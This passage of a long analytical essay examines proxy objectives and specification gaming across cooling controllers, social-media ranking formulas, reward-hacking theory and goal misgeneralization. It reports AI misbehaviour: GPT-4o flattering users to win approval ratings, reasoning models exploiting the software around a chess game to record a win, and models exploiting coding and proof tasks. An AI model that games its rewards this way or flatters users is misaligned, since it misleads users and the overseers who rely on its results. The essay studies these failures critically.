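In practice, a temperature limit applies to a sensor's reading. In one of Luo and colleagues' buildings, the main water supply had a limit of 45°F. The sensor inside a chiller read 2 degrees higher than the one on the main supply, so BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which made the main sensor read 45°F. Luo and colleagues regard this as a clever correction for a badly calibrated sensor, which is right if the main sensor was accurate. If the main sensor was reading too low, BCOOLER would have sent out water that was too warm while the reading stayed within the limit.

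A separate check doesn't help if it uses the same faulty reading. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter can fail together with the system it supervises when both rely on the same corrupted camera images or map. Taking the median of several sensors protects against one bad sensor, but not against a fault that affects most of them.

A fallback also works only if there is time to switch to it. A cooling plant changes slowly enough for a person to notice a problem and switch back to the old controller. In the tall plasma on TCV, the main instability could grow almost threefold in under a millisecond, so only an automatic system could have taken over in time. The operators could still change the network between experiments, because TCV is a research machine and each experiment was short.

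The hardest case is a harm that no sensor measures. Cooling towers can spread Legionella, a bacterium that grows in warm water and causes a severe form of pneumonia. A temperature sensor would not detect the bacteria, and an optimizer rewarded for saving energy has no incentive to avoid conditions that help them grow. Engineers could limit the water temperature or require regular disinfection, but only if someone thought of the danger first.

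Most of the limits that Luo and colleagues report correcting were too strict. That is reassuring, but it may partly reflect which mistakes are easy to find. Engineers soon notice a limit that is too strict, because the search runs out of permitted actions or wastes energy, but they may not notice a missing limit until someone is harmed.

BCOOLER had few ways to cause such harm because it could change only 12 settings, each within a fixed range. Much of the safety in these systems comes from restricting what the optimizer can do, even though it acts on an open world. That protection weakens as an optimizer gains more kinds of action, because engineers must anticipate and measure more consequences.

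## Recommender systems that maximize engagement

A recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos each user of a platform sees, is much harder to confine than a controller for a cooling plant. The largest ones serve billions of people, and no sensor records whether they are glad they saw what they did. Platforms therefore score their systems mainly on engagement, which is measurable behavior such as clicks, replies and viewing time.

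Engagement is a proxy for what people value. It has diverged from the intended outcome in ways that researchers can measure, but the measured effects on political attitudes are smaller than many critics expected.

### How a feed ranks posts

X, the platform formerly called Twitter, has published a description of its main feed. The process has four basic steps:

1. The system collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the platform.
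2. A neural network uses the user's past behavior to predict how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways.
3. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.
4. After some filtering and adjustment, it shows the posts with the highest scores first.

The weights can differ greatly. In the code that Twitter released in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes, according to CSMaP, a research center at New York University. In X's 2026 code, a like has a weight of 0.5 and each second of viewing has a weight of 0.004, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, so 125 seconds of viewing add as much to the score as a like that is certain to happen.

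A simple version of the formula is

score = a × P(click) + b × P(reply) + c × expected seconds of viewing

where P is a predicted probability and a, b and c are the weights. Suppose the system has to rank these two posts:

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Expected viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking video | 30% | 1% | 40 seconds |
| Political insult | 20% | 6% | 15 seconds |

With a = 1, b = 5 and c = 0.01, the cooking video comes first:

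- Cooking video: 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.75
- Political insult: 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.65

If the company raises b to 30 because it wants more conversation, the video scores 1.00 and the insult 2.15. The insult outranks the video whenever b exceeds 7. The predictions haven't changed, and the formula counts an angry reply the same as a friendly one.

Adding another term can reverse the order again. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that Twitter's 2023 formula put a high weight on predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested in this tweet". If the chance of that click is 1 percent for the video and 4 percent for the insult, a weight of −50 lowers their scores to 0.50 and 0.15.

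### YouTube and Facebook change what they count

YouTube's recommendations originally aimed to increase views, which rewarded videos with enticing thumbnails that people clicked on and then abandoned. In 2012 YouTube said it had switched to watch time, favoring videos that increased the total time a viewer would spend on the site, including on later videos. YouTube reasoned that people who watch more are happier with what they have found, and added that more watching would bring its partners more revenue.

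Watch time is a better proxy than clicks, because videos that viewers abandon add little to it. But people can watch for hours and regret it. According to Fortune (2019), YouTube changed its recommendations again in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged partly by viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

Facebook made its best-known change in January 2018. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that product teams would now aim to help people have "more meaningful social interactions", as Fortune (2018) reported. Internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 show how Facebook turned this aim into a number, which staff called MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the main weights:

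| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people were connected only through a group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A comment could count as significant if it had at least five tokens, which are roughly words. A stranger's insult of that length could therefore be worth 9 points.

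Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. It also used experiments that showed how likes and comments affected the number of new posts people wrote, so the weights reflected how much activity an interaction produced as well as how meaningful people found it. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that Facebook had a less public reason for the change, which was that comments, likes, reshares and original posts had all been falling.

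The change largely worked by the company's own measures. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined.

Publishers and political parties adapted too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had caused its posts to go from 50 to 80 percent negative. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. These reports are worrying, but they have no comparison group, and a party has a motive to blame an algorithm for its own negative campaigning.

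Press coverage often focused on the angry emoji, which initially earned five times as many points as a like. The Cato Institute objects that the other reaction emojis earned the same, and that people used "Love" 25 to 30 times as often as "Angry". This is a good reply to the claim that Facebook specifically rewarded anger, but it doesn't address the 30 points for comments. Facebook later cut the angry emoji's value to 1.5 points and decided in 2020 to cut it to zero.

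### What users see and what they say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023, the researchers collected the top ten tweets from each feed for 806 users, then asked the users about each tweet in random order. Both feeds came from the user's own account, so the comparison controlled for whom each user followed.

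The ranked feed was more divisive than the chronological one. Its tweets were 0.24 standard deviations (SD) more partisan and 0.24 SD more hostile to the other political side. The largest difference was in anger, at 0.47 SD. If anger follows a bell curve, the average ranked tweet was angrier than about 68 percent of the chronological ones. Users also felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets (0.17 SD).

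Overall, users wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06 SD), but they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political tweets (0.18 SD). Engagement was therefore a reasonable proxy for what users wanted to see in most of the feed, but a bad proxy when the tweets were political.

Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten tweets that each user most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents hardly changed. Using stated preferences instead of behavior may therefore strengthen echo chambers, although the researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from.

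*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer experiment, which tested feeds designed to be less divisive. The researchers used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. They assigned 9,386 American users to one of five new ranking methods or to the usual feed for six months around the 2024 election. One method promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, while another added news from reliable sources.

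The new feeds made reported experiences slightly worse (by 0.038 SD), mostly because of two methods, one that added news and one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. On average, people spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. If X was trying to maximize viewing time, its own ranking had not done so, at least on the desktop computers in the experiment.

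### Whether feeds change attitudes

A feed can show people angrier posts without changing their views for long. Most of these experiments measured affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but their polarization did not detectably change over periods of up to three months. Related experiments removed reshared posts or political ads, or reduced posts from like-minded sources. According to Stray and colleagues, none of these changes affected polarization.

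Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a possible reason why switching a ranking system off has so little effect. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its ranked feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 SD and made opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD more conservative. Switching the other way had no significant effect on opinions.

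The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the feed was turned off. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8 percent of those who were not switched. Switching feeds did not affect polarization in either direction of the switch. Only about 1,200 participants started with the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users because they had chosen an unusual setting.

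Two experiments that targeted hostile or constructive posts did change polarization. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day test with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the researchers moved them up or down the feed without removing any. According to Northeastern University, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points cooler.

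In the six-month experiment, Stray and colleagues' new feeds together narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 points. The change is small, but it equals about two and a half years of the recent rise in American polarization. The method that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarization without significantly worsening the experience users reported. The researchers found no effect on well-being or support for partisan violence.

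These experiments all changed the feeds of a limited number of people, while politicians and publishers kept writing for everyone else. If Facebook's weights led a party to campaign more negatively, people in both the treatment and control groups would see the more negative campaign. The experiments can't measure that effect, which could be larger than the ones they do measure.

### Whether recommenders learn to change people

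Russell makes the stronger claim that a system built to maximize clicks will learn to manipulate users so that their clicks become more predictable. On this view, the system finds posts that suit a person's tastes and also changes those tastes to suit the posts.

Whether training would reward shifting a user's preferences depends on the period over which the objective counts clicks. Suppose a user sees ten posts a day and clicks on half of them if they are varied. The user clicks on only 30 percent of partisan posts at first, but on 80 percent after ten days of seeing nothing else. Over the first ten days, varied posts would earn 50 clicks and partisan posts 30. Over 30 days, varied posts would earn 150 clicks, while partisan posts would earn 190, because they would earn 160 in the last 20 days.

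If a user has a 50 percent chance of clicking on each varied post and a 30 percent chance of clicking on each of the others, a system that scores each post by its own chance of a click will always pick the varied ones. A system that maximizes total clicks over the month will do better by changing the user so that they click more. Making the user more predictable helps this system only because it comes with more clicks, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but adds nothing to the total.

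As X describes it, its recommender is the first kind of system, since it predicts engagement post by post. YouTube's 2012 objective covered later videos as well as the next one. Companies also test changes to their ranking systems and keep the changes that bring people back. These tests could select for changes that alter users' habits, even if the ranking system never plans beyond the next post.

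The best evidence for Russell's claim is that X's ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, which then changed what those people saw. But the system may have promoted those accounts because people clicked on them at the time, rather than because of their later effects. Gauthier and colleagues also did not set out to test whether users became easier to predict.

The evidence that YouTube leads viewers step by step to extreme videos is also weaker than it once seemed. Milli and colleagues cite later studies in which viewers often reached these videos through subscriptions and links from other sites. Russell describes a behavior that an optimizer with a long enough horizon could learn, but none of these studies shows a deployed recommender doing it.

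### A chatbot that flattered its users

A recommender can choose only among posts that already exist, which limits how extreme its choices can be. Training a chatbot on users' approval gives the optimizer many more options, because the chatbot writes its own replies.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. It praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said that several changes had probably combined to cause the problem, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings can favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Similarly, increasing the weight a recommender system gives to replies can eventually make it rank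 a political insult above a cooking video.

The checks before release were also partly at fault. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery among the tests it used to decide whether to release a model. The user trial was a poor substitute because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward.

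This was specification gaming, because the model earned good ratings for answers that failed to help people. The change was easy to reverse, since users noticed it quickly and OpenAI still had the previous version. A slower drift towards flattery would have been harder to notice, especially if users enjoyed it.

### Whether the objectives failed

Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, told Hagey and Horwitz that with any optimization "there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited". On this view, angry posts are an ordinary side effect that a separate team can reduce. The evidence partly supports this. Twitter's ranked feed was somewhat angrier than the chronological one, but users liked it slightly more overall.

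The American experiments don't show how bad the effects can get elsewhere. As Metz notes, Myanmar became known in 2018 for the deadly impact of hate speech spread on Facebook. Hate speech can also spread through ordinary sharing, so this case doesn't show how much of the harm came from ranking. But it would be wrong to call any harm that did come from ranking an "ordinary side effect."

Facebook's written objective was also a large part of what the company intended. An internal Facebook document lists MSI among the company's "core growth metrics". When the company switched ranking off for some users, they immediately used Facebook less, according to a 2018 staff presentation described by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. MSI could still be a good proxy for the health of the business even though it fell short as a proxy for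 meaningful contact.

This affected which fixes the company would make. Facebook's staff found that one part of the formula helped false content spread by favoring posts likely to attract comments and reshares as they passed from person to person. In the spring of 2020 the company gave that part less weight for posts about civic issues and health. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other posts. She wrote afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but "We wouldn’t launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

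A feed that made people angrier could still benefit the platform by bringing them back the next day. Google's chip designers had no such conflict, because a layout with a low proxy cost but bad timing was no use to them.

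## What the cases share and where they differ

Facebook's engagement score left out much of what users wanted, but BCOOLER's reward left out even more, since it counted only a cooling plant's energy use. The written objective alone therefore can't explain why BCOOLER turned out better. This table compares all ten cases on the five questions that the boat race illustrated.

| Case | Does the objective match the outcome? | Are the actions closed? | Can a candidate fool the evaluator? | Who or what checks the output? | Main repairs |
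|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Almost exactly | Yes | Briefly, until lost games correct the network | Matches against other programs | Rules for unfinished games and resignations |
| KataGo | Almost exactly | Yes | The network, but not the final score | Outside attackers, after release | Training on ring positions |
| AlphaFold | Closely for prediction, poorly for design | The choices are, the chemistry isn't | Yes, in design | Laboratory tests | A second model to write sequences |
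| AlphaChip | No, timing is missing | Mostly, it only places components | No, but the cost is a weak guide | Design software and engineers | Density limit, new weights |
| Compilers and AlphaDev | Yes for defined behavior, no for secrets | Yes | Only where tests replace proofs | Proofs or exhaustive tests | Extra tests, optional safety checks |
| AlphaEvolve and similar systems | Depends on the evaluator | Varies | Often | Proofs, experts, daily use | Stricter evaluators |
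| Theorem provers | Yes, if the statement is right | Yes, if only the proof can change | The kernel hardly ever, other software sometimes | Independent checkers, experts | Corrected statements, whole-file checks |
| Simulators and games | Often not | Yes | Yes, through errors in the physics | Researchers, players, stewards | New rewards, rules and physics |
| Cooling and fusion | Not for cooling, mostly for fusion | No, but limits narrow them | Yes, through faulty sensors or simulators | Automatic limits, operators | More limits, better data |
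| Recommenders | No | No | Yes, through users' habits | Surveys and trials, mostly of engagement | New weights |

An obvious explanation for the successes is that the task was closed and the objective was exact. This fits AlphaZero and theorem proving well, and it fits compilers where the program's behavior is defined. A closed task is not enough if the objective is inexact, as with the creatures that won by falling over.

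Whether an objective exactly matches what was intended also depends on what actions the system can take. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes tests in which researchers told reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 to beat a chess engine. When the models rated the engine too strong, they often exploited flaws in the software around the game to register a win. AlphaZero could only choose legal moves, so it could not record a win without winning the game. A model that can edit files may be able to, which makes the recorded result only a proxy for winning.

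The explanation does not fit chip placement, protein design or cooling, where the objectives had large gaps. The chip layouts and proteins turned out well mainly because people checked candidates by measures that the search had not optimized. Cooling turned out well mainly because engineers limited what the controller could do.

A check can only reject candidates, so it helps only if some of them are good. If one design in 200 works, a laboratory needs about 200 tests for each success, but if only one in a billion works, it will probably never find it. The first protein rings failed because too few good designs reached the laboratory.

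Recommenders have weaker versions of both protections. Nobody reviews a feed before a user sees it, and platforms judge changes largely by engagement, which the system already maximizes.

### When a proxy can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict test for a safe proxy. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

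J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's expected total reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a change that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it can never give a higher score to the result the owner likes less, because only the kitchen is left out and cleaning it can at most make up for one other room.

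This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic half the time, and otherwise cleans nothing, scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. One that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, although the owner would prefer the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the robot can choose any mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or gives every policy the same value, which makes it useless. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies, or only policies with very little randomness, are considered.

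With a finite set of policies, however, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor a perfect match, except in the unusual case where the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this exception, which was missing from the original result.

These theorems fit some of the cases in the table. The objective in chess ranks policies almost exactly as people would, and a safety envelope restricts the available policies. But restricting the policies only guarantees that a safe proxy exists, not that the engineers have found it.

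The definition is also too strict to separate the successes from the failures. A single reversal, however small, makes a proxy hackable. AlphaChip's proxy cost is hackable because it can rank a somewhat slower chip above a faster one. A reversal counts even when the search would never find the better policy, as in Skalse and colleagues' example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They acknowledge that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

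*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It covers proxies that correlate with the true reward, and counts one as hackable only if optimizing it gives a worse result than a reference policy. This is closer to what engineers want to know. If Trane's controller is the reference, BCOOLER's energy reward would count as hackable on its own, but not with the engineers' limits in place.

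*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result for simulators. If the policies can include any mixture of actions, a simulator that doesn't rank them exactly as reality does will reverse the order of at least two, unless it or reality makes them all equally good. Even a finite set of policies does not guarantee that a safe imperfect simulator exists. Small reversals may be harmless, though, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an optimizer can plan without a large one:

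H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

H is the safe horizon, measured in steps that each earn between 0 and 1 point. δ is the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for what happens next, and ε is the largest reversal the designers will tolerate. If δ is 0.01 and ε is 1 point, H is 11 steps. Making the simulator 100 times as accurate raises H only to 101 steps, or about one second in a simulator that takes 100 steps per second. This is a worst-case guarantee, and many longer simulations work well, but small errors can add up quickly.

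### Two goods that share a budget

Hackability only means that a reversal exists somewhere. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when optimizing a proxy will do harm. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, and more of each is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot maximizes a proxy that counts only some of the attributes.

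They first make Russell's argument about omitted variables precise by proving that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum.

Suppose the true value is √a + √b, the proxy counts only a, and a and b share a budget of 10. The world starts at a = 2 and b = 5, with 3 units unspent.

| a (the proxy) | b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3.65 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
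| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The optimizer first spends the unused budget, which raises the true value as well as the proxy. After that, every unit it adds to a comes out of b. The true value starts to fall, but it stays above its starting level until a is about 9.7. An engineer who stopped at a = 9 would therefore be correct to report an improvement.

If a and b have separate budgets of 5 each, the harm disappears. The optimizer raises a to 5 and gains nothing by lowering b, so the true value ends at 4.47. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged and the proxy values the others correctly, every gain on the proxy is a gain in true value.

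The example also shows why crude limits can work well. If engineers keep the shared budget but require b to be at least 4, the optimizer stops at a = 6 and b = 4. The true value is then 4.45, almost the best possible. But to set this limit, the engineers have to know that b matters, just as programmers have to know that a compiler may leave a password in memory.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every level of value, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or bad.

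Neth's philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the omitted attribute may have a floor that prevents serious harm. If the example started at a = 2 and b = 2, full optimization would raise the true value from 2.83 to 3.16 and leave people better off. The condition is too strong because it excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get. The true value in the example can't fall below zero, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the optimizer can still do harm.

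Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute omitted from the proxy starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. When this condition holds, fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The example meets the condition when it starts at a = 2 and b = 5, because no state with b = 0 is worth more than 3.16.

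This condition is better because it depends on the actual starting point and doesn't require unlimited harm. But it is harder to apply in advance, since someone has to know how much would be lost in the worst trade-offs. Like the original theorem, it describes only where optimization ends and doesn't show how soon things get worse.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can keep the robot useful by changing the proxy while the robot works, so that the proxy always counts the attributes that matter most at the time. The designers of Gran Turismo Sophy did something similar with their penalties. Changing the proxy this way requires that the robot not waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or stop them from changing its objective. Neth objects that people would also have to measure how much each attribute matters, and that they used a proxy because they couldn't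 do this. Sophy's designers avoided this difficulty because stewards could recognize bad driving without a formula for it.

### Why more search can help or harm

An evaluator's errors matter more as the search gets stronger. Suppose its score is the candidate's true quality plus an error. But if the error is always between −1 and 1, more search is useful, because the top-scoring candidate can be at most 2 points worse than the best one available, however many candidates the search tries.

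Now suppose that one candidate in a million is worthless but gets a score 100 points too high. A search through 100 candidates will almost certainly include none of these, but a search through 10 million will almost certainly include at least one. The evaluator's average accuracy is nearly the same in both examples.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study this mathematically in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They prove that the law's effect depends on how common very large errors are. In the weak form of the law, further optimization becomes useless, and in the strong form it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign form, in which the proxy becomes less informative at high scores but optimizing it still achieves the goal. Maier and colleagues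 point out that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

This fits AlphaFold's record as an evaluator, which was much better for predictions of real proteins than for freely searched sequences.

### When a correct objective teaches the wrong goal

An optimizer can also go wrong when its objective is exactly what people want. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that gives a reward only for reaching a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, skillfully avoiding obstacles.

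The CoinRun agent is an example of goal misgeneralization. It kept its skills but used them to run to the right instead of to fetch the coin. This differs from specification gaming because the agent scores badly on the written objective. Longer training on the same levels may not help, since running right and fetching the coin earn the same reward on those levels.

Training on a correct reward left two parts of the agent's network with different goals, both wrong. The part that estimated future reward gave its highest estimates next to the wall at the end of the level, where the coin usually was. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, the part that chose actions kept it running right in all 114 trials in which it got that far.

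In another game, the same researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every one let the agent open more chests. When keys were plentiful, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all, although half were useless.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order. It trained alongside a bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced this bot with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the new bot too and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving.

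More varied training often helps, but designers can only vary the features they think of. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method in which the agent learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train on the new levels without rewards.

AlphaZero had little trouble with differences between training and use, because matches have the same rules and mostly the same kinds of position as training. Theorem provers have further protection because Lean checks every new proof, whatever the prover learned in training. Most of the other systems had to work on proteins, buildings or people that differed from their training data, so even a perfect objective would not have guaranteed good results.

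These experiments don't show how often goal misgeneralization happens in practice. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it, although they came across one, the agent that followed the wrong bot, in an existing system.

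## Whether the successes rebut the claim

The successes refute one version of the claim, that strong optimization alone is enough to produce perverse solutions. AlphaZero won by playing good chess, and more search only helped theorem provers find valid proofs.

The best-known versions of the claim are more careful than that. Russell's applies when an objective leaves out something people care about, and the objective in chess leaves out almost nothing of that kind. Yudkowsky's covers most objectives that people might write down or teach, but not all, so checkmate can be an exception. Bostrom's is about machines that surpass people at nearly everything, and AlphaZero does not.

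A success is stronger evidence against the claim when the objective was flawed. AlphaChip's proxy cost left out timing, and on the BlackParrot processor the layout with the lowest proxy cost had the worst total timing. Yet a chip with that layout would have run only about 9 percent slower than one with the human expert's layout. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's version of the claim, which predicts a weird extreme. It would be stronger if engineers had not already ruled out the most obvious extreme, stacking every component in one spot.

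### Would anyone deploy a badly aimed system?

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a different rebuttal in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). In the classic picture, machines keep getting more capable, and people must learn to give them the right goals before some deadline. Garfinkel thinks goals and capability usually develop together. For example, the metal strip in a thermostat bends as the temperature changes and cuts off the current, which gives the thermostat both its aim and the means to achieve it. A reinforcement learning system starts out acting at random, and the same feedback makes its behavior both more purposeful and more skillful.

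Suppose a developer trains a simulated robot to clean houses and rewards it for removing dust. The robot may throw out dusty valuables or rip open the couch to reach the dust inside. The developer would notice this long before the robot became superhuman, and would not sell it. To make a useful product, the developer would first need a better way to teach the robot what people want, such as training it on human feedback.

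Garfinkel's argument fits much of the record. Sony's team, for example, kept changing Sophy's penalties until stewards and test drivers accepted its driving. But Garfinkel assumes that developers will run into perverse solutions. He disputes the inference from a failure in development to a disaster in use, so his argument mainly weakens Bostrom's version of the claim.

Garfinkel also suggests the best reply. An AI system that plans cities might be good enough to produce sensible-looking plans but still make serious mistakes that nobody can detect. Garfinkel calls this an "unhappy valley". OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users was a mild case, since the update did well on the standard evaluations and trial users seemed to like it. A company may also knowingly deploy a system that serves the company's interests better than its users' interests, as the history of Facebook's feed suggests.

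Garfinkel also argues against predicting how a technology will turn out by counting its possible designs. Nearly every combination of open and closed windows on an airplane leaves at least one open, but planes don't fly that way, because people choose the combination. Similarly, most possible objectives could be dangerous even if most of the ones people use are not. This is a good objection to arguments that treat an AI's goal as a random draw. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's version, which is about objectives that people would actually try to give a machine.

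### How close is close enough?

Grace considers systems that people deploy with slightly wrong goals. People's values differ, and even one person might reach different conclusions after different periods of reflection. Human values therefore cover a region rather than a point, and a future run by an AI with goals inside that region need not be worse than one run by other people. Grace argues that what matters is the distance between the intended goals and the learned ones, which more training data should reduce.

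The earlier example of two goods that share a budget of 10 shows why the kind of error matters. The true value, √a + √b, peaks at 4.47 when a and b are both 5.

| What the optimizer maximizes | a | b | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5√a + √b | 6.9 | 3.1 | 4.39 |
| √a | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| 1.5a + b | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Overvaluing a by half reduces value by only 2 percent, while ignoring b reduces it by 29 percent. This supports Grace's view that a small error in a weight is much less serious than an omission. But optimizing the last objective produces no b, even though the objective includes b, because it has no diminishing returns. An objective can therefore look nearly right and still lead to an extreme outcome.

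The average distance can also be misleading if a system searches for high scores, as the failed protein rings showed. So Grace's argument is most convincing against the step from a small error to a catastrophe, and least convincing against Yudkowsky's claim about the highest-scoring solution. Grace also makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the intended goal, since its real goal could be almost anything.

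Language models seem to support Grace's view. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers*, Salib and Goldstein (2025) observe that these models learn largely by imitating people and do not appear to maximize anything. But newer models also train on problems with checkable answers, which resembles AlphaZero's training, and Salib and Goldstein warn that this could make the models' behavior less human again. Language models have found exploits in coding and proof tasks, which suggests that the warning is reasonable.

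### The chessboard and the real world

Russell thinks people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly once AI is used outside the laboratory or an artificial setting such as a simulated chessboard. On this view, AlphaZero's success is unsurprising and provides little evidence about open-world goals.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, partly agree. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they acknowledge that such agents did not advance from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended problems with rewards that seem ill-defined.

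They count data center cooling among the earlier successes, but real cooling systems were never a closed problem. BCOOLER saved energy without obvious harm even though its reward was very incomplete, so an incomplete objective is not enough to cause a bad outcome. This is compatible with Russell's statement, because he denies only that good outcomes are guaranteed. The chessboard contrast explains why success at chess does not refute Russell's version of the claim, but showing that harm is likely takes more evidence.

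Chess engines may be weak evidence for either side because they have no goals beyond the board. The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* points out that a trained engine doesn't look for extra games or try to frustrate a human opponent. "Trying to win" describes its moves, but it would also describe the moves of systems that behave very differently away from the board. If so, AlphaZero's play is not evidence that a more general agent would be either fair or relentless. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2020) argues that a system like AlphaZero could not turn itself into a general agent through self-improvement, although people could build one.

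In the discussion below the post, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, agrees that chess engines are safe but gives a different reason. A chess engine has so few possible outputs that someone could list them all and check that none is dangerous. Nobody could do this for a general system. This explanation is more useful because it also helps explain why engineers could make BCOOLER safe by limiting its 12 settings.

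The lack of wider goals matters more for Russell's separate claim about power-seeking than for his claim about perverse solutions. The CoastRunners boat also had no goals outside its game, and it still went in circles.

### Repairs and real-world rewards

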